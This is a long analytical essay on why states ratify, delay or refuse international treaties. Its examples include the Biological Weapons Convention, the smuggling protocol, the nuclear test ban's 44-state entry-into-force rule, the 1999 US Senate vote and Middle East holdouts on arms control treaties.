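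"Political will" explains less in the study than its place on the list suggests. Schloenhardt and Macdonald apply it especially to states that had the money and a serious smuggling problem but still had not ratified. In practice, the term covers whatever a lack of capacity and irrelevance cannot explain. Their most useful evidence on this point is that 25 states that had not ratified took part in the Bali Process, a non-binding forum on people smuggling. These governments were willing to discuss the problem but not to accept legal duties. They may have feared falling short of those duties or disliked being bound at all.

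A state worried about costs can sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, a formal statement that limits what the state accepts, if the treaty permits one. El Salvador did this when it ratified the protocol, stating that it would return smuggled migrants "to the extent possible and within the means of the State".

*Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?* (Roberts, Parks and Vásquez, 2004) scored 192 countries by how many of 22 global environmental treaties each had joined by April 1999, then tested which national characteristics predicted a high score. The best predictor was the number of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) in a country. With other factors held constant, a country with one standard deviation more NGOs scored almost one standard deviation higher. The full model accounted for about 76 percent of the variation between countries.

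They also tried a measure much closer to capacity, an index of government effectiveness that covers the quality of public services, the competence of civil servants and the credibility of official policy. On its own, the index had a correlation of 0.62 with ratification, accounting for about 38 percent of the variation. But it was no longer statistically significant when the model also included the number of NGOs and the range of a country's exports.

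Capacity may still matter despite that result. Countries with competent governments probably tend to have many NGOs as well, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression. The NGO count dates from 2000, after the ratifications it is used to explain, and it includes every kind of NGO, not only environmental ones. Some of the estimates cover as few as 98 countries because data were missing for many others. The safest reading is that weak governments joined fewer environmental treaties, for reasons that may have had little to do with staffing.

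Roberts and colleagues also found that countries dependent on a few exports, which they took as a sign of a weak position in the world economy, ratified less. This was largely because those countries had fewer NGOs and less accountable governments. Among countries that were alike in those respects, the ones with narrower exports ratified somewhat more, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity alone.

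### Why a weak state might join sooner

Wang (2016), in *Treaty Commitment as a Signaling Device*, argues that low capacity can speed up ratification. He studied the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose members promise to work towards rights such as health care, education and an adequate standard of living. In his account, governments ratify to signal to demanding groups at home that they are determined to carry out the policies in the treaty. Governments that cannot afford large social programmes have more reason to send this signal, because those that already run such programmes can point to them instead.

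Wang tested this with a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes a state's chance of ratifying at a given moment if it has not yet done so. He measured capacity by government spending. States that spent more took longer to ratify, as he had predicted. Centralized states ratified sooner than federal ones. Wang attributes this to the covenant's right of self-determination, which threatens a government less when its regions have little power.

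Government spending is a rough measure of a state's capacity to carry out a treaty. It reflects political choices as well as ability, and it is weak evidence of whether the foreign ministry has a competent treaty office. The covenant is also unusually lenient. Each member must take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" and achieve the rights progressively, so a poor country can fall far short of full health coverage without clearly breaking the treaty. Wang's finding may not extend to treaties that set the same fixed duties for every member.

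If any government can ratify without giving anything up, voters should learn nothing from ratification about which governments mean it. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, points out that an institution can require sacrifices as a condition of membership, and that joining can then be a credible signal of a state's intentions. The covenant demands few such sacrifices at the start. Wang's mechanism therefore works only if voters overestimate what ratification commits the government to, or expect opposition parties and courts to hold the government to its word later.

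The two accounts can be reconciled by asking who would notice a failure to comply, and what would happen next. Velia gains from joining when

B > A + pL

where B is the benefit of joining, A is the work of joining, p is the chance that anyone exposes a failure to comply, and L is the damage that exposure would do. Suppose that Velia can't comply, and that B is 10, A is 4 and L is 20. If p is 0.1, the right-hand side is 6 and Velia joins. If p is 0.5, it is 14 and Velia stays out. A more capable neighbour that expects to comply has nothing to expose, so tighter monitoring does not put it off in the same way.

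Weak monitoring therefore makes joining easier for a state that can't keep its promises, and such a state may even join first if it has more to gain from the gesture. Enforcement makes joining harder for the same state. The burden of joining still matters, though. If A rises to 12, Velia stays out even when nobody checks compliance. Some governments may be too weak to join even a weakly monitored treaty. There is a hint of this in Wang's notes, where he lists nine states that had not ratified the covenant by the end of 2010. Three of them (Comoros, Haiti and Myanmar) were also among the 32 states outside the BWC in 2009.

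An enforced duty deters a weak state only if that state would have to perform it. Almost every poor country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, but most of its inspections concern chemical weapons sites and chemical industry, and a country with neither has little to inspect. The smuggling protocol comes closer to imposing an enforced duty that a weak state would have to perform. The UN office that looks after the protocol cannot enforce it, but the states that want smuggled migrants returned are often rich and would press a source country to take them back.

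### Joining without being able to comply

The BWC's yearly reports are the best evidence of what happens after states join. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024) draws on interviews with 53 experts between May 2023 and January 2024, including 38 who worked on or with national delegations. Many said the first report takes much more effort than later ones, because officials have to find out which laboratories and programmes count and which ministry, agency or company has information about them. In later years, several delegations simply updated the previous report.

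The same few people often write reports for several bodies. Officials who fill in the BWC forms may also report under resolution 1540 and on their country's readiness for epidemics under the World Health Organization's rules. Much of the information overlaps, but a government can reuse it only if someone knows what each body asks for. Interviewees said this was especially hard for states with small disarmament delegations. The researchers invited people and offices in 87 countries but spoke to people from only 24, so they may have missed some of the governments with the least time to spare.

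In 2023, 104 of the convention's 185 members, or about 56 percent, sent a report. The number had never passed 100 before, and until 2021 it had never exceeded half of the membership. Completing a first report seems to help states keep reporting. Of the 128 states that had sent at least one by 2020, 88 reported in half or more of the following years. But states that complete a first report may already have had stronger bureaucracies, so this does not prove that helping a state with one report would lead it to report regularly.

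Lack of capacity explains only some of the missing reports. Members disagree about whether reporting is compulsory, because the parties called it "politically binding" but never wrote it into the treaty. Interviewees also suggested that participation is low because governments generally see little value in the reports. Members may submit in any of the UN's six official languages, and nobody translates the reports. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. Even well-resourced governments often lack the time to analyse what others send, so a ministry that is able to report could reasonably decide to use its staff for other work.

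The burden also depends on what a country has to report. A state can tick "nothing to declare" on the forms' cover page, so a small country with no vaccine factory, biodefence programme or high-containment laboratory could finish much of its report quickly, though someone would still need to know that it had nothing to declare. Members may also submit a single form and leave the rest for another year.

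A state can have the capacity to comply when it joins and lose it later. Syria ratified the smuggling protocol in 2009, two years before its civil war began. By 2015 the war had displaced millions of people, and smugglers were taking many of them abroad. Schloenhardt and Macdonald judged that the ratification had no practical effect. Rich, stable states can also fall short. Korula cites a 1992 report that Norway, widely seen as a leader on the environment, would probably miss its commitments under 12 of the 27 major international agreements it had joined.

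Fear of failing to report is a weak reason for a poor state such as Djibouti to stay outside the BWC, since 81 members sent no yearly forms in 2023 and kept their membership. But a state can't avoid the work of joining, because somebody has to take the file through the ministries and get the document of accession signed.

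## Signed but not in force: domestic approval and entry-into-force rules

Even a government with enough lawyers and money may fail to become a party to a treaty it has signed, because a parliament, a court or a coalition partner may refuse to approve it. If the government does ratify, the treaty may still bind nobody because too few states have ratified it, or because particular states whose ratification it requires have not. Both problems have kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of force for thirty years.

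### Who can block approval at home

In political science, a "veto player" is any person or body whose agreement is needed for a decision. A prime minister with a loyal majority in a single chamber faces few veto players, while an American president faces many. The most important is the Senate, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty.

Thimm (2016), in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, argues that domestic approval hurdles explain American absences better than national interest does. One of his examples is the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities. Its drafters modelled it closely on a 1990 American law, so joining required almost no change in American policy. In December 2012, 61 senators voted for it, a majority but short of the two-thirds required.

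Many treaties never reach a vote. In 2009 the Obama administration told the Senate that it wanted to join the nuclear test ban treaty and the conventions on the law of the sea and on discrimination against women, but none of the three had reached the Senate floor when Thimm wrote. The United States took 40 years to complete domestic approval of the Genocide Convention, which the UN adopted in 1948. The Senate consented in 1986, and Congress passed the implementing law in 1988.

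Thimm cites legal scholar Nico Krisch's count of 38 treaties that more than half of the world's states had ratified. The United States had ratified 24 of them, or 63 percent, compared with a world average of 76 percent and 93 percent for the Group of Eight industrial powers. Most of the other seven also need parliamentary approval, so that requirement cannot explain the gap. The Senate's two-thirds rule might explain it, but so might American power, since a strong state can often get what it wants without a treaty. The count cannot separate these two explanations.

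Courts can also stop a ratification. Bulgaria signed the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women in 2016, and two years later its Constitutional Court ruled that the convention conflicted with the constitution. A government's political allies can delay an agreement too. In India, left-wing parties whose votes kept the government in office held up a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States from 2007 until July 2008, when the government gave up their support and survived a confidence vote. Ministries tend to hold up treaties less publicly. In Tanzania, officials could not agree on which department should handle the Biological Weapons Convention.

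Sometimes the government that signed a treaty leaves office before ratifying it. In its last weeks, the Clinton administration signed the statute of the International Criminal Court, partly to keep a say in how the court developed. The Bush administration later renounced the signature.

A leader may also sign a treaty expecting the legislature to reject it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway and never submitted it to the Senate. Signing pleased environmental voters and foreign governments, and the Senate took much of the blame for the United States not joining. Observers cannot easily distinguish this from a sincere attempt that ran out of time. One clue is whether the government ever asks for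 approval, as Clinton did in 1997 when he sent the Senate the nuclear test ban treaty.

### Diplomats sign, parliaments wait

After the attacks of September 2001, diplomats at the UN in New York urged their governments to sign a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. The number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many of them were slow to ratify. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz use this episode to introduce the more general argument that diplomats become attached to treaties they help write. They have put their own wording into the text and traded concessions with colleagues who expect them to keep the bargain. They press their governments to sign, but they have little influence over the parliament that must approve the treaty later.

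To test this, the two political scientists studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, on subjects from human rights and crime to trade and the environment. All were open to every state and had separate steps for signature and ratification. The data show when each of 193 states signed and ratified them, up to 2008. Like Wang in his study of the social rights covenant, they used a Cox model to estimate what made a state more likely to sign or ratify.

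Nobody has recorded how much each diplomat contributed to the 52 negotiations, so Elsig and Milewicz used the size of each state's mission to the UN in New York as a rough substitute. For 13 prominent treaties, they also found lists of each country's delegates.

| Measure of participation | Effect of one more person on the chance of signing | Large compared with small team (90th and 10th percentiles) | Effect on ratification |
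|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 52 treaties | 0.8 to 1.9 percent higher | 1.14 to 1.37 times as likely to sign | None found |
| Delegation to the talks, 13 treaties | 1.5 to 5.3 percent higher | 1.05 to 1.17 times as likely to sign | Found in one model, gone once they added other controls |

The ranges come from models with different control variables. Delegation size has a modest effect on signing across most of its range. A state with 19 people in New York was at most 37 percent more likely to sign than a state with two. Much larger differences, such as the nearly fifteenfold one between a delegation of 52 and no delegation, occur at extremes that few states come near.

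It is less clear that attachment explains the result. A government that already wants a treaty has reason to send more people to write it and would be more likely to sign anyway. Elsig and Milewicz controlled for wealth and checked military and industrial power, but these do not measure how much a government cared about a particular treaty. The negotiators' recollections they quote can be read this way. A Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol was pleased with one article because it repeated the instructions from his capital almost word for word, so his government presumably liked it as well.

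The gap between signature and ratification doesn't depend on that explanation. Established Western democracies ranked highest for signatures, while newly democratic states in Eastern Europe ranked highest for ratifications. Security treaties, which here include those on crime and diplomatic relations, were 37 to 56 percent more likely to be signed than human rights treaties, but only 18 or 19 percent more likely to be ratified.

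Elsig and Milewicz also tested an index of political constraints, which measures how many institutions can check a government, and found no significant effect on signature or ratification. This result fits poorly with Thimm's argument, but the index covers policymaking in general rather than the rules for approving treaties, so it could easily miss a two-thirds requirement in one chamber of one country.

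Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson examined the same delay in 2013, using bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties are a useful comparison because they are numerous, follow similar templates and rarely make headlines, so ideology should matter less. Yet many remained unratified. According to Elsig and Milewicz's summary of the study, governments were most likely to overlook obstacles to ratification when political systems were unpredictable and when governments had difficulty seeing the obstacles in the other state.

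Brazil's government signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s, met resistance in Congress and ratified none of them. The treaties could not enter into force without Brazil's ratification, even if its partners had approved them.

An investment treaty between two states enters into force only if both approve it. If each had an 80 percent chance of approving it within two years, and the chances were independent, the chance that both would approve it would be 64 percent. The odds get much worse as more states are required, even if each is very likely to ratify. If a treaty required 44 states and each were 98 percent likely to ratify, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 10 percent.

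### How 44 states came to hold a veto over the test ban

The central rule of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article I, forbids each party to set off a nuclear explosion for any purpose and requires it to prevent such explosions on territory it controls (reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Diplomats negotiated the treaty from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus.

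*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) gives the fullest account of how negotiators settled the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's entry-into-force rule. Johnson had campaigned against testing for Greenpeace and reported on the talks from Geneva, and she thinks the rule was a mistake. Her history also draws on interviews with ambassadors from both sides of the argument.

The dispute was really about eight states. Five were the nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had stayed outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could build them. Almost every other state had already given up nuclear weapons under other treaties. Britain, France, Russia and China did not want to stop testing for good unless India, Israel and Pakistan were also bound, while the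 United States insisted only on the five nuclear powers.

Hardly any state could accept a rule that named the eight, though that would have been the simplest way to write it. Japan and South Africa feared that it would give India, Israel and Pakistan a recognized status as nuclear powers. Egypt and other Arab states objected to anything that seemed to legitimize Israel's arsenal. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, and preferred to appear in a list of more than 40 countries. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that in effect singled out the eight, which dismayed all sides.

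Negotiators therefore looked for a technical criterion that would include the eight without naming them. In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a draft requiring ratification by the 37 states due to host certain seismic stations or laboratories for the treaty's monitoring network. According to Dutch officials, he meant it as a placeholder. China and Russia had warned that they would reject any draft without a strict entry-into-force rule. But scientists objected to involving their network in the dispute, and in June India announced that it would not sign and withdrew from the network.

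The final text used a different criterion, which India could not escape by withdrawing its stations. It lists the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. A research reactor was enough to put Peru, Vietnam and Zaire on the list, which gave each of them the same power as the United States to block the treaty's entry into force.

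India regarded the list as an attempt to pressure it into joining and blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Governments could now sign the treaty, but it still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

Delegations had proposed several rules that would have avoided this. Comparing them with the position in November 2026 shows how much the choice mattered.

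| Proposal | Condition | Would it be met now? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 ratifications | Yes |
| Australia and Indonesia | 60 ratifications | Yes |
| Sweden | 40 ratifications, including the five recognized nuclear powers | No |
| United States | A high share (95 percent) of listed states | No; on the final list, 42 of 44 |
| Russia | 65 ratifications, including every state with reactors or nuclear research | No |
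| Australia, borrowing from Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone | A list, but each ratifying state may waive it for itself | Yes, for states that chose to |
| Austria | Ratifying states may agree to apply the treaty provisionally | Only if they agreed to |
| Adopted text | All 44 listed states | No; 35 of 44 |

A rule requiring only a set number of ratifications would have brought the treaty into force years ago, since 148 states had ratified it by the end of 2008. But the treaty would not have bound the United States, China or India, and Britain and France might have refused to join on those terms. It is also doubtful that governments would have ratified at the same pace under such a rule, because some may have ratified quickly knowing that the treaty was unlikely to bind them soon.

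The negotiators allowed states that had ratified the treaty to call a conference on speeding up its entry into force if it was still not in force three years after opening for signature. These conferences have met regularly since 1999, but they can only encourage other states to ratify and cannot waive the list of states that must do so.

### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban, and he sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on it for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal with other agreements first. Democrats kept demanding a vote. In late September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered to hold one within about two weeks, and the Democrats accepted before they had enough votes to approve the treaty.

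Opponents made two main arguments. The first was that nobody could verify the ban, because a country could set off a very small explosion, or muffle a larger one in an underground cavity, without others being sure it had done so. Press reports just before the vote said that the Central Intelligence Agency could not monitor low-yield Russian tests with confidence. The second was that a permanent ban might leave the United States unable to fix a fault in its own weapons that it could not yet foresee. The country had stopped testing in 1992 and was building a programme of computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check its ageing warheads. The directors of the weapons laboratories testified that the programme was promising but that it would take years to show that it worked.

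Supporters answered that the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and would gain from a ban that froze this advantage. It was already observing a moratorium, so the treaty would mostly restrain others. They also argued that tests too small to detect would be of limited use to a country trying to develop new weapons. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice, and Clinton had promised to do so if a serious fault appeared in a warhead.

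Once supporters realized they would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a postponement. Changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few determined opponents refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Only four Republicans voted in favour.

Unlike the disability convention, the treaty lacked even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide this vote. Partisanship and a rushed schedule probably widened the margin of defeat, but many senators also believed that the treaty was bad for American security. The technical case against it has since weakened. A panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2012 that the country could maintain its warheads without explosive testing, given enough money and skilled staff, and that detection of foreign tests had improved greatly. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

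### Russia's withdrawal and the nine missing states

Russia ratified the test ban treaty on 30 June 2000, less than a year after the US Senate had rejected it. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking that ratification. Russia's stated purpose was to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, adds that the first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification, and that the Biden administration officially reversed this position but did not act on the change.

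Russia could simply withdraw its ratification because the treaty had never entered into force. If it had been in force, Russia would have had to follow its rules on leaving, which require six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify the decision. Russia remains a signatory, so it should still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it says it will not test unless another country does so first.

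The test ban treaty (CTBT) still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 listed states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel as having signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification. No listed state has ratified since Indonesia in 2012. The total number of ratifications has kept rising, and reached 179 in July 2026 when Tonga became the last Pacific state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Tonga is not on the list, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entering into force.

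Domestic approval is a plausible obstacle in the United States but a poor explanation for most of the other states. China's government has long said that its legislature is reviewing the treaty, but the Communist Party controls that legislature. A review lasting a quarter of a century suggests that the leadership is waiting for something else, most likely for the United States to ratify. North Korea also has no independent parliament that could block approval.

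Other governments have also done less than they could to change these decisions. Oxford Research Group's *Reviewing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at 20* argues that the United States and Australia could have asked India for progress on the test ban when they negotiated civil nuclear deals with it, but put more pressing aims first. It also suggests that some listed states may increasingly appear to be blocking the treaty over regional disputes. They can do this because the treaty needs every listed state to ratify it, so a government that wants a concession on another subject can simply withhold ratification.

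The larger powers' moratorium on nuclear testing, which they have kept since the 1990s, looks less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), a Russian diplomat replied to such threats in November 2026 that Moscow would have to take "appropriate and proportional" countermeasures if anyone tested. He thought it too optimistic to rule that out.

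### What operates without the treaty in force

In 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The plan is for 337 stations and laboratories around the world. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound sensors detect very low-frequency waves in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

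More than 90 percent of the system is now ready. Its data go to Vienna, where staff combine them and share them with all 188 signatories, including those that have not ratified. Robert Floyd, the commission's executive secretary, described the arrangement in a Kommersant interview published in November 2026, Черненко's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Russia still operates the 32 facilities it hosts. The last of them was certified in December 2023, the month after Putin signed the revocation.

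The monitoring network was only about 60 percent complete when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, but Johnson's book reports that 20 stations detected the explosion, some by its shock waves and others by its radioactive traces. The network has since recorded five more North Korean tests.

The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force, but it can practise inspections. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, in which about 250 experts with 150 tonnes of equipment searched for evidence of an imaginary explosion. It was the third such exercise, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

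Inspections would matter most for very small explosions, which monitoring stations might miss or fail to identify. Such tests worried senators in 1999, and Trump's accusations against Russia and China in 2025 raised the same problem. A state that rejects the treaty because small tests are hard to verify helps prevent inspections, which are the best way to check for them.

Funding is another weakness, because stations need repair and replacement whether or not the treaty is in force. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about a budget with no nominal growth and urged states in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times.

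Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The treaty is not the only reason for the decline, since the Cold War had ended and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing several years earlier. But India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only states known to have tested since, are the three listed states that never signed.

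### Three rules for entry into force

The simplest rule sets a low number of ratifications and doesn't say whose they must be, which protects a treaty against delay by any single government. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications, and the sixty-fifth, in October 1996, started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. Johnson argues that this helped the Clinton administration win over the Senate, because the United States would have lost posts and influence in the new organization if the convention had taken effect without it. The Senate consented in April 1997, days before the deadline. The test ban's rule created no such deadline because that treaty could not take effect without the United States.

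A low ratification threshold achieves little if the states that matter most stay out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021 with 50 ratifications, none from a state that has nuclear weapons. A low threshold does not guarantee quick entry into force either. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications but still does not have enough.

Requiring named states to ratify before a treaty takes effect protects a state from being bound while its rivals are not. This rule suits a treaty that would be worthless or dangerous without certain members. But every state on the list gains a veto, and the list stays fixed as circumstances change. Johnson doubts that the NPT would have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968, since China and France did not join until 1992. By then the treaty had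 been in force for more than twenty years, and its growing membership had become a reason to join.

Whether a treaty requires ratification by particular states seems to depend on its subject as well as on bad luck. Diallo's (2014) undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, coded 74 treaties by whether they required ratification by particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties did. Diallo argues that demanding rules guard against states that benefit from others' restraint without joining. That explanation is plausible, though the sample is small and one student did the coding.

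The third rule, which requires acceptance by a share of existing parties, mostly applies to amendments. The London Protocol of 1996 restricts the dumping of waste at sea. In October 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate interventions in the sea to counter climate change. In 2012 a private project had dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada to make plankton grow. The amendment would forbid such ocean fertilization except for legitimate scientific research under a permit, and parties could later extend it to other techniques.

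The London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering enters into force 60 days after two-thirds of the protocol's parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. The protocol had 53 parties in early 2023, so the amendment needed 36 acceptances. Almost ten years after its adoption, it had six: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway.

The number of acceptances required also rises as states join the protocol. It had about 43 parties in 2013, so two-thirds was 29. Ten new parties since then have raised the requirement by seven, more than the number of acceptances in the same period. A state that joins the protocol without accepting the amendment makes the amendment harder to bring into force, even if the state has no objection to it.

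A two-thirds rule protects treaty members from a small group that wants to rewrite the treaty, and it keeps most members under the same rules. It fails because not responding has the same effect as refusing, so the geoengineering amendment could be stopped without any party opposing it. Few companies were fertilizing the ocean, so ministries had little reason to prioritize the amendment.

Amendments to the same protocol's technical annexes take effect faster, 100 days after adoption for every party that has not objected. In November 2006 the parties amended an annex to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed, and the change was in force by February 2007. A related 2009 amendment, to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage, changed the main text and so needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. It was still not in force ten years later, when the parties agreed that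 states wanting to use it could apply it provisionally.

| Rule | Example | Protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low number of ratifications | Chemical Weapons Convention: 65 | Delay by a single state | The treaty begins without the states that matter most |
| Named list | Nuclear test ban: 44 states | Being bound while a rival is free | One listed state can stop it for everyone |
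| Share of existing parties | Geoengineering amendment: two-thirds | A minority changing the rules | Inaction blocks it, and new members raise the target |

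## Security rivals and free-riding

The nuclear powers insisted on a list of named states in the test-ban treaty because they did not want to stop testing while a rival could carry on. Staying outside a treaty can serve a state's interest when it fears that a rival will not be bound. It can also let the state free-ride, benefiting from other states' restraint without accepting any in return.

One way to distinguish fear of rivals from free-riding is to ask whether a government would join a treaty if it were certain that every other state would join and comply. A government that only feared its rivals would join, while a free-rider would still stay out.

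Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to join a treaty and give up a weapon. A state gains 5 if both disarm and nothing if neither does. It loses 8 if it disarms alone, and gains 3 if only its rival disarms. If p is the chance that the rival disarms, joining is worth 5p − 8(1 − p) and staying out is worth 3p, so joining is better only if p is above 0.8. Good inspections might raise p that far. But if being the only armed state were worth 7 instead of 3, no value of p would be high enough, because the state would do better outside the treaty even if it were certain that its rival would disarm. Game theorists call the first case an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

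Official statements are an uncertain guide to which case applies, because governments readily say they fear a neighbour but seldom admit they want an advantage over one.

### Egypt, Israel and Syria

Egypt signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It was already concerned that the convention did not explicitly ban the use of germ weapons and had no robust verification, according to *Egypt Biological Chronology* (2011), produced for NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Ten weeks after signing, Egypt's interior minister said that the country's enemies would never use such weapons because Egypt had "adequate means of retaliating without delay".

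Egypt later put more emphasis on Israel. In 2006 its ambassador, Sameh Shoukry, told a conference of BWC members that Egypt supported the treaty's moral aims but was troubled by weaknesses in how states carried it out and by conditions in the Middle East. He said Israel had a nuclear arsenal and had consistently refused to sign the BWC. Egypt also refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention to protest Israel's nuclear weapons, according to NTI's profile of Egypt.

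Egypt gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons in 1981, when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 2025 statement for the United Nations, Egypt complained that Israel was the only Middle Eastern state still outside that treaty and called the result a "dangerous imbalance". Egypt has little left to bargain with on nuclear weapons, so joining the other two treaties may be the only concession it can still withhold.

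Weak verification can't be Egypt's main objection, because the chemical treaty has inspectors and Egypt has not joined that either. It is harder to tell whether Egypt is protecting a bargaining position or actual weapons. Its forces used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s. The American arms control agency reported in 1995 and 1996 that Egypt had developed biological agents by 1972 and had probably kept the capability. But *Jane's Defence Weekly* found no evidence in 1996 that Egypt held or was developing biological weapons, and Russian intelligence had reported in 1993 that there was research but no sign of an offensive programme.

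Israel signed the chemical treaty in 1993 but has not ratified it. Before Syria joined, Israeli officials said their country would not ratify until its neighbours did, according to The Forward's *Israel Won’t Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*. Senior foreign ministry figures also claimed that Iran, a member since 1997, was hiding a large stock of chemical weapons. If they believed this, their neighbours' ratification would not have been enough to reassure them.

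Israel has complained mainly about verification of the test ban. *Why States Follow the Rules* (Kreps and Arend, 2006) cites a statement made at a 2001 conference by the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, who doubted that the monitoring system would catch violators and questioned its "immunity to abuse". He also wanted other Middle Eastern states to adhere to the treaty in a way that Israel could verify. Iran's deputy foreign minister told the same conference that many arms control treaties lacked full support in the region because of Israel's nuclear programme. Egypt and Iran will not ratify the test ban until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), a network of European research institutes.

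| State | Treaty | Stated condition for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Chemical Weapons Convention | Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Egypt and Iran | Nuclear test ban | Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Chemical Weapons Convention | Its neighbours ratify first |
| Israel | Nuclear test ban | Better verification, and neighbours whose compliance it can check |
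| Syria, before 2013 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Syria | Biological Weapons Convention | Egypt and Israel are also bound |

These conditions are circular, so no state in the table can meet its rivals' demands without giving up its own. A regional treaty could in principle bind them all at the same time. In 2018 the UN General Assembly voted to convene a yearly conference on a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which had met five times by November 2024. According to Egypt's statement, every state in the region except Israel took part, and the United States did not come as an observer. The conference decides everything by consensus, so Israel would have had a veto if it had attended. Egypt said that talks needed only "political will", but Israel has long argued that disarmament has to follow peace and recognition by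 its neighbours.

A state can join a treaty despite regional rivalry. Iran ratified the chemical weapons treaty without waiting for Israel, perhaps because Iraq had attacked its soldiers and civilians with poison gas in the 1980s. Most Arab governments also joined. Hart, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said in Global Issues' *Chemical Arms Treaty Holdouts Include Volatile Syria* (2012) that these accessions had weakened the argument for waiting until the whole region disarmed. Syria also abandoned that argument less than a year later.

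### How Syria joined in 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and he asked Congress to authorize air strikes on Syria. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria deposited its document of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention five days later, and the convention took effect for it in October. The Security Council made the destruction plan binding and warned that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply.

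Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention even though Israel had not met its stated condition of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either the condition had never been Syria's real reason for staying out, or the threat of an American attack outweighed it. Syria also joined within weeks, in the middle of a civil war, which shows how little legal and administrative work matters when a government's survival may be at risk.

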